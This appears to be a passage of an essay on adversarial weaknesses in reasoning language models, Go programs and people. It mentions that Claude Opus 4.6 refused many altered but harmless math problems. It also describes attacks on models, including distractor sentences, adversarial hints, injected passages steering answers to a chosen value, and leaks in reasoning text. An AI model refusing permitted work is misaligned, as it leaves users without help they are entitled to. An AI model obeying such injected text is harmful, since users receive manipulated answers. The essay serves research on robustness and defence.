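In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written largely by an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them less than a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. The company revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

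Mint reports that OpenAI identified the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Either way, the model and any checks before publication had missed it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can calculate the model's average success rate, so the release mainly shows its best performance.

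Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for irrelevant sentences that mislead a model when added to any mathematics problem. They searched using a weaker model, DeepSeek V3, then tested three sentences on reasoning models: general financial advice, a piece of trivia, and a suggestion of a wrong answer. On 225 problems, DeepSeek R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. A smaller model trained on R1's output reached 8%, or 2.83 times its usual rate.

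This tripling may exaggerate the effect. A problem counts toward the 4.5% if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. If R1 made independent errors on 1.5% of its attempts, it would get about 4.4% of unaltered problems wrong at least once in three tries. It is unclear whether the baseline allows for this. Individually, the suggested answer doubled R1's error rate and the financial advice raised it by 70%, but the trivia had no effect. The sentences also more than doubled answer length in 16.2% of cases for R1 and 9.9% for OpenAI's o1.

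Newer models seem to handle fixed disturbances better. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways that left the mathematics unchanged. For example, they reversed the word order or mixed the text of two problems together, always explaining how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely held up. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the altered problems, which is a different failure from getting them wrong. Five openly available reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average and failed completely on some of the changes.

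Nobody designed those changes to defeat a particular model, but *Seirênes* (2026) describes a small model trained to write misleading hints for another small model. The hints usually start with a sound step and then introduce a false one. They also misled GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Misleading hints are harder to ignore than irrelevant sentences, because a model has to find the flaw in an argument. But irrelevant details can still make smaller models much less accurate. *DAGGER* (2026) reports accuracy drops of 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points for reasoning models and as much as 40.7 for standard models. The reasoning models also wrote about five times as much text per problem.

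### Detecting an error

A model that is less confident when it is wrong has a signal that it should check its work. Researchers call a model *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. To measure this, they sort answers into groups by confidence and compute the *expected calibration error*:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|.$$

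Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, and $n$ is the total. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

Some evidence is encouraging. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the probability of being right in five reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4), compared with 0.48 in other models. Overconfidence still grew as tasks became harder.

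*ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the result, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and always stating 50% would score 0.25. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, so a recent model can still be badly calibrated.

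Both of these measures are averages, so rare failures barely change them, just as they barely change an average score in Go. If a model always gets one kind of question wrong with 99% confidence, and such questions make up one in 1,000, they add at most 0.001 to its expected calibration error. KataGo's estimates before it loses a ring are errors of this type.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also reports calibration error for each model's worst confidence group. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had average errors of only 0.12 to 0.13, but in their worst groups, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had errors of 0.5 and 0.75.

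Confident mistakes remained common in later models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents from six laboratories, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. Under the original scoring, the agents stated confidence above 80% in 120 of their 167 wrong answers (72%). A provisional review of the scoring reduced the number of wrong answers, and the share above 80% fell to about half. GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidence of 90% or more in almost every answer, so its confidence is a poor guide to which answers to check.

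Working through a problem can also make a model more confident without making it more accurate. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they solve a problem. Confidence after solving was often the better predictor of whether the answer was right. On logic problems, however, Sonnet's calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472, and the chance that it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 76.7% to 69.5%.

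A user's objection can also warn a model of an error, but it helps only if the model can judge whether the objection is correct. A model that abandons right answers as readily as wrong ones hasn't detected an error. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answers easily when contradicted, while Gemini 3 Pro was much more stable.

### Mistakes in a model's own output

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. They tested models that predate today's reasoning models, and later experiments have separated some of the causes of these failures.

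Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to correct a mistake because they don't know better or because they don't apply what they know. He showed each model the same wrong answer in two ways, once as part of the user's message and once as the start of the model's own reply. In the simplest example, the answer to 1 + 1 is given as 3. The model corrected the user, but when the mistake was in its own reply, it ended the reply there. Tsui defined the *self-correction blind spot* as

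$$1-\frac{P(\text{right final answer}\mid\text{mistake in its own reply})}{P(\text{right final answer}\mid\text{mistake in the user's message})}.$$

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's mistakes but only 28% of its own therefore has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 openly available models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Among commercial models, the blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

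Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table compares standard models, the same models with this prompt, and their reasoning versions. It gives the share of problems on which each reached the right answer after a mistake in its own reply:

| Standard model | As usual | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
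| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

The standard models could usually correct the mistake but didn't try. Tsui traced this to their training examples, which rarely show anyone making an error and then fixing it. Reasoning models, whose training examples contain many such corrections, had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with their own mistakes than with the user's. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 of these corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

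These results favour the optimistic argument, but Tsui inserted the mistakes himself. He also tested errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When he presented these as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to see the remaining errors, or they may have had it and not used it.

Models assign higher confidence to an answer when it is their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports cases in which a model's confidence in a wrong answer was near zero when the answer came from the user, but up to 60% when it came from the model itself.

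Better models may find their remaining errors harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model did, and proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors. The pattern could also be a selection effect, because a strong model has already solved the easy problems and its errors come from the hard ones. The result matters more for exploitability than its explanation does, because an attacker needs an error that the system doesn't correct.

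There is less evidence about whether models can locate an error than about whether they can detect one. Tsui cites earlier research that attributes many failures of self-correction to difficulty locating errors. An error's position also matters in long arguments. One wrong sign undermined three of the withdrawn manuscripts, so correcting only their final statements would have left the error in place.

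### More thinking time

A reasoning model can use more computation on a problem by writing a longer chain of steps, much as a Go program can examine more positions. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) reported that this extra computation often protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini from attack.

In one set of tests, each model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker succeeded if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42. As the models spent more time thinking, the attacks succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The models had no training against these attacks.

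The benefit depended on having a clear rule. When the models had to decide whether a request broke a policy on harmful content, attackers found wordings that the policy did not clearly cover, and more thinking did not reliably help. Zaremba and colleagues say that extra thinking helps a model apply a rule only if the model has learned the rule and can distinguish instructions from other text. A blind spot is harder to correct because the model's own judgement of the situation is wrong. The attackers also had limited practice. In one experiment they had at most 25 attempts per problem, whereas the ring adversary in Go trained on about a million games.

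Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the comparison on 12 openly available reasoning models. They varied the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that language models read and write. QwQ-32B correctly ignored about 35% of the unrelated instructions in its input with the shortest reasoning and about 75% with the longest. The length of the reasoning made little difference to refusals of harmful requests.

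The result reversed when the researchers judged the reasoning text itself, which some services show to users. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of containing something the model should not reveal, then the chance of at least one such token in $L$ tokens is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

If each token independently has a probability $p=0.0001$ of introducing forbidden content, the chance that such content appears at least once is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In one model, R1-Qwen-14B, the share of reasoning texts free of forbidden content fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. This matters a great deal if the text contains a secret, but less if the model only mentions a malicious instruction while deciding to ignore it. Wu and colleagues accept that the practical risk depends on the attacker's goal.

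*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) challenges the optimistic argument more directly by identifying tasks on which longer reasoning makes the final answer worse. The simplest task describes two objects, such as an apple and an orange, and asks how many objects there are. The answer is always two, but the prompt also includes one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or snippets of code.

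The researchers compared reasoning lengths by requesting shorter or longer reasoning, and by collecting five answers to each question and ranking them by length. On questions containing irrelevant mathematics, Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% accuracy to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer in both comparisons. DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% when questions included five irrelevant statements, but only in the ranked comparison. OpenAI's o3 was steadier than either model. A mistake can itself make an answer longer, so R1's result doesn't show that length caused the errors. The evidence from Claude is stronger because its accuracy also fell when the researchers requested longer reasoning.

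The written reasoning shows that models made some of these errors after reaching the right conclusion. They often considered the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant details and finished with a wrong one. In the longest answers to logic puzzles, they tested one arrangement after another and questioned deductions that were already sound.

Familiar wording caused a related failure. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. One describes a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to apply its complicated solution. Adding further irrelevant statements helped o3, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

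Longer reasoning did not cause this harm on standard arithmetic tests, and the study's models date from 2025 or earlier. The results show that longer reasoning can do harm, but not how often it harms current models in ordinary use.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the findings by proposing that extra thinking adds more robustness when the attacked input is closer to the training data. As evidence, it reports that less robust models also benefited from thinking when the attacks were weaker and so moved inputs less far from the training data. It also predicts that already robust models gain the most. If this is right, extra thinking will help least with the inputs that cause blind spots, since these are often rare or absent in training.

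### Why search in Go is a weak form of reflection

Search lets a Go program reconsider its first choice, but it judges most of the positions it examines with the network that made the first judgement. Let the true value of a position be $v$, and suppose the network's estimate after $N$ similar positions further ahead is

$$\bar v=v+b+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i.$$

The $e_i$ are chance errors and $b$ is an error shared by all positions of this kind. If the chance errors are independent and typically 0.3 in size, averaging 10,000 of them reduces their effect to about 0.003. But averaging doesn't reduce $b$. If a ring is certain to die, so that $v=-1$, and the network rates every such position at about +0.9, the average after 10,000 positions is still about +0.9.

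The search avoids this shared error only when it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture or the end of the game, so deeper traps still worked.

Asking a language model to check its answer again can fail in the same way. Suppose a model answers a question 11 times and takes a majority vote. If each attempt is wrong 30% of the time, the vote is wrong only about 8% of the time. But if the question falls in a blind spot and each attempt gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time, the vote is wrong about 92% of the time. Repeated checking then makes the result less likely to be right while making it look more reliable.

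The comparison with Go is limited because a reasoning model can write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. This lets it do calculations that it couldn't do in one pass, such as keeping a running parity. When it rechecks its work, it can also use knowledge that it didn't use at first. This happened in Tsui's experiments, though much less often with mistakes that the models made naturally.

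### Exact methods

A program or a formal proof can check an answer without relying on the model's impression of it. In Go, for example, a program that marks the stones it has visited counts the liberties of a ring as easily as those of a straight chain.

But this program wouldn't have helped KataGo, whose network already receives exact liberty counts and makes its mistakes on harder questions, such as whether a group has two eyes. An exact method helps only if it answers the question the system gets wrong. The nim-sum does this in Nim, but in Go a program could settle only local fights that it can search to the end.

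Mathematics has a better exact tool in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Infobae, about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release have Lean proofs, and Sutherland is mainly concerned about errors in the rest. The extra work can be fairly modest. Mint reports that, according to OpenAI, its model took 88 hours to produce its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and formalisation and verification took another 17. Lean can't determine whether the formal statement captures the problem mathematicians meant to solve, so people still have to check the statement and its assumptions.

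A model also has to call the tool. If it is confident in a wrong answer, it may not run a program to check it, so even a perfect tool can be useless when the model fails to detect its error. *Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) found a similar failure in older models, which had the knowledge to solve problems containing a hidden trap but didn't apply it unless prompted.

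The presence of code does not guarantee a better method either. In Gema and colleagues' counting task, irrelevant code reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from near-perfect to about 80% with extended reasoning. A direct test of the optimistic argument would give a model ring positions and the ability to run programs, without mentioning rings, and record how often it ran a suitable check before anyone told it that its answer was wrong.

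Letting a model use tools while it reasons can create new weaknesses, because an attacker may be able to trigger a harmful action before the model reaches its final answer. Wu and colleagues showed this in a small demonstration. The model might recognise the manipulation only after the action has happened.

### Retaining the correction

A deployed language model usually has fixed parameters, like the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked. Unless its developers retrain it, it keeps a lesson only while that lesson is in its input. Notes saved from earlier sessions can make a lesson last longer, but only if the model receives the right note at the right time.

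Information in the input can prevent errors that longer reasoning introduces. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. When the researchers included 16 examples with known grades, it kept relying on study hours however long it reasoned.

Keeping more text in the input can also lower accuracy. Golikov and colleagues gave models several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Accuracy fell in all five openly available models as the number of earlier problems grew. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were more resilient, but the researchers tested them with at most four problems because of the expense.

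A saved note about an error is useful only if it records the real cause. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compares six frontier models' explanations of a mistake with their accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and finds that the explanations do not always match this behavior. A plausible explanation in one conversation is therefore weak evidence of what the model will do in the next.

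Further training can make a correction permanent, and some of what a model learns from it carries over to new subjects. More than 98% of the examples Tsui used to train the Llama model came from outside mathematics, yet the model learned a general habit of rechecking that reduced its blind spot on mathematics problems.

Training on particular errors has a more mixed record. In the 2024 research on trap problems, this training greatly improved performance on traps but could lower accuracy on ordinary problems. In Go, the nine-round defender kept what it had learned about earlier rings but lost to new variations.

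Variations on a mistake matter most to an attacker, because a system that remembers only the exact mistake remains open to similar ones. The study that introduced the trap problems also tested them on people. Each person got only two, because anyone who discovered one trap would start looking for others, which would have affected the results.

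## Whether people can be exploited in the same way

People may also have blind spots that nobody has found. Every human Go player is highly exploitable by the formal definition, since KataGo beats even the best of them in almost every even game, but this only shows that KataGo is stronger. The ring attack is more surprising because a beginner-level strategy beats a superhuman program. The human equivalent would be a simple strategy that reliably makes skilled people fail.

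### Steering people's choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) came close to repeating the Go experiment on people. They trained a small recurrent network to predict people's choices from records of ordinary play, because training an adversary directly on volunteers would have taken far too many trials. They then froze this model, trained an adversary against it by reinforcement learning, and tested the adversary on new volunteers.

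Their first task comes from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to compare psychological principles with quantitative models as ways of influencing choices. A person chooses between two squares 100 times and learns after each choice whether it earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares will give a reward. It tries to make the person prefer one square, the target, but must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. The 157 volunteers chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 50% for someone with no preference.

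In simulations, the adversary rewarded the target when the model was likely to choose it, and rewarded the other square when the model was unlikely to choose that one. Some simulated players tried the other square, got nothing and went back to the target. The adversary then put a reward on the square they had just left.

This steering doesn't necessarily reduce people's rewards. A person earns 25 rewards by always choosing the target or always choosing the other square, and an average of 25 by choosing at random. The 70% therefore measures the adversary's influence over people's choices rather than how exploitable people are.

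The second task counts the mistakes people make when they must press a key for 90% of the symbols they see and not press it for the rest. The adversary controlled only the order of the 350 symbols and received no information about the person. It spread the rare symbols through the session but put more of them towards the end, when people in the earlier data had made more mistakes. Volunteers made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. That is 23% more errors, but the error rate rose only from 2.7% to 3.3%.

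The third task is a ten-round game of trust. In each round, a person receives 20 units of money and can send some to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Swindlers have long used this pattern, so the weakness it found was already known. Another adversary, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, left a smaller gap between them than random repayment did.

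The adversaries had finished training before the volunteers played against them. They exploited tendencies that the volunteers shared with the people in the earlier data, although in two of the tasks the adversaries also adapted to each person's choices. A news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, misleadingly suggests that the machine discovered people's weaknesses as they played.

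### Pictures that mislead people

Small changes that fool image classifiers rarely fool people who have time to look. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore showed each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds. They designed the changes to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs pictures roughly as the eye does. The 38 participants then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

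People made more errors on these pictures than on control pictures where the same change was applied upside down, so added noise alone can't explain the effect. When neither label was correct, they tended to choose the one the change favoured.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe what appears to be the same experiment and estimate that the changes raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the controls. Some of this increase may have occurred because the changes hid useful parts of the picture. In a separate test with no time limit, people mislabelled 13.5% of the altered cats and dogs and 8.9% of the controls.

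Veerabadran and colleagues then tried much smaller changes and let people take as long as they wanted. In one experiment, people saw two versions of a picture, for example of an omelette, and chose the one that looked more like a cat. One version had been altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". When no pixel value changed by more than two brightness steps, 52% of people's choices across all such pairs followed the alterations, compared with 85.3% for a network that they had not used to design the alterations.

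The people in this experiment weren't making a mistake, because neither picture showed a cat. When they named single pictures, they made relatively few errors even with changes of 16 steps. These results show that people and networks respond to some of the same faint patterns, but these patterns have little effect on what people recognise.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much stronger effects when they designed image changes using adversarially trained networks. They showed people altered pictures of animals for 200 milliseconds and offered nine labels. About 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the changes were aimed at a particular wrong label, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size designed on an ordinary network had almost no effect.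 One likely reason is that adversarial training stops a network from relying on faint textures, so an attack on it has to alter shapes and markings that people also use.

| Experiment | Viewing time | Size of change | Effect on people | Effect on networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 63–71 ms | Up to 32 brightness steps per value | Error rate up by 4–9 points | 57–89% of attacks succeeded |
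| Veerabadran and colleagues | Unlimited | Up to 2 steps per value | 52% of choices followed the change | 85.3% of choices followed it |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 200 ms | About 20 steps per value, if spread evenly | About 90% of answers changed | Robust networks needed about half as large a change for the same effect |

It is unclear how many of the changed answers in the last row are errors, because a large enough change to a picture also changes its correct label, and only human judgement can determine when this has happened. Elsayed and colleagues could claim to have fooled people because viewers with more time generally gave the original answer. Gaziv and colleagues found similar effects for viewing times of up to 0.8 seconds, so some of their pictures may have changed category.

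People can also recognise what misleads a network without being misled themselves. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people often anticipate the labels that networks give to strange pictures. But this depends on which labels people can choose from. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, people had to choose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp for an orange curve that a network had labelled a volcano. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, that paper argues that the agreement between people and networks is weak.

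### No one can copy a champion

These effects may be small only because the attacks were weak. The ring adversary played about a million practice games against an exact, frozen copy of KataGo. A human champion playing one-hour games for eight hours a day would need more than 340 years to play that many, and would learn from them. An attacker who could practise against a frozen copy of the champion might find a simple strategy that wins every time. Since no one has been able to do this, the lack of a known strategy is only weak evidence that none exists.

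The picture studies have the same limitation. Researchers can't calculate which pixels would most mislead a particular brain, so they attack a network and test whether the result carries over to people. Elsayed and colleagues accept that people with unlimited time might be highly vulnerable to changes that researchers can't find using these networks. Gaziv and colleagues regard their results as lower bounds for a similar reason.

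Dezfouli and colleagues partly overcame the problem by attacking a frozen model of human behaviour instead of people. Their adversary made the model choose the target 76.4% of the time, so it lost only some of its influence against real people. But these models had at most ten recurrent units and only had to predict choices in a very simple task. Predicting how a Go champion will reply in an unfamiliar position is much harder.

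People often answer the access argument by pointing out that amateurs beat the Go adversary immediately. According to *Human games*, the novice who beat the ring adversary also beat the passing adversary, by 253.5 and 314.5 points. These wins show that people don't share KataGo's blind spots, but people could have others. Attacks often fail against opponents they weren't trained on, even opponents that aren't robust. Those that Wang and colleagues trained against the final KataGo network did poorly against a weak early version.

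The choice experiments show the same thing. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each choice brings. That adversary got Q-learning to make the target choice 73.4% of the time, but got the model of people to make it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on the model of people got Q-learning to make the target choice only 55.2% of the time.

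The access argument doesn't explain why people learn the defence so easily. It concerns how hard it is to find a weakness, but once someone has found one, a short explanation helps a novice more than extensive retraining has helped a program.

### Better concepts

People may resist the ring attack because they understand surrounded groups better. A novice who knows that a group needs two eyes or a way out can apply that rule to a ring of any size. This advantage would remain even if an attacker could copy the novice and practise against the copy without limit.

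Nothing in principle prevents an AI system from having equally good concepts, but nobody has a reliable way to train them into a system. Go programs learned to handle the rings they had seen but failed on new ones, and reasoning language models correct only some of their own mistakes. People's concepts don't always protect them either. In the task with two squares, the adversary exploited people's ordinary habit of returning to whichever option has been well rewarded.

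### Learning between encounters

A champion who loses in a strange way can study the game and avoid repeating the mistake. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability $w$ in each of $N$ games. A frozen system loses about $wN$ of them. If a learning system needs $k$ losses to master each variation, and the attacker has $m$ variations, its losses from the attack are at most about

$$mk.$$

With $w=0.97$ and $N=1{,}000$, the frozen system loses 970 games. A system that needs five losses to learn to counter each of ten variations loses about 50. Learning can therefore limit the losses even if the underlying weakness remains.

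A deployed AI system could share this advantage by updating during use. In the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, training the defender took about one-eighteenth as much computation as training its attackers, and an attacker facing a program that kept updating would have to train a new attack each time. But the defender learned from large numbers of training games, whereas a person can learn from one loss and an explanation. The calculation above also assumes that the attacker eventually runs out of variations.

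Updating also lets an attacker manipulate what a system learns. Q-learning updates after every reward, and the adversary steered it by controlling those rewards. Users could mislead an AI system that learns from them in the same way. People have a partial defence because they consider who is giving the feedback. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* reports that people in a similar choice task learn more from credible feedback. Developers could imitate this by updating a system only on results they have checked, though it would then respond to new attacks more slowly.

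### Private models and repeated probing

People are also harder to exploit because no frozen copy of them exists to practise against. An AI company can keep its model's parameters private, but users can still practise against the same fixed system. The company can limit how often they do this. At 100 games a day, one account would need about 27 years to play a million games, but 1,000 accounts would need ten days. An attacker may not need that many games against the real system, since Dezfouli and colleagues built a useful stand-in for people from records of human behaviour.

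An operator could also watch for repeated probing. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% before it loses a ring. If its estimates were accurate, it would lose about one in 100 games after first reaching 99%. Two such losses in a row to the same opponent would happen by chance about once in 10,000 pairs of games, and three about once in a million sets of three. On a server with thousands of players, flagging opponents after two losses would produce some false alarms, but flagging them after three would produce very few.

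This check uses only results, so it doesn't require the program to identify its mistake. But it can't prevent the first loss, and it won't catch an attacker who practises on a downloaded copy, wins one important game and leaves. The Go studies didn't test such a monitor.

After an alarm, the operator still needs something safer to switch to, such as a human reviewer. But *Position (2025)* argues that tests of AI-assisted decision-making must include human weaknesses, and it describes an attack that works through its timing. A reviewer who watches for rare alarms has a job much like the key-pressing task, in which an adversary caused extra errors just by choosing when the rare symbols appeared.
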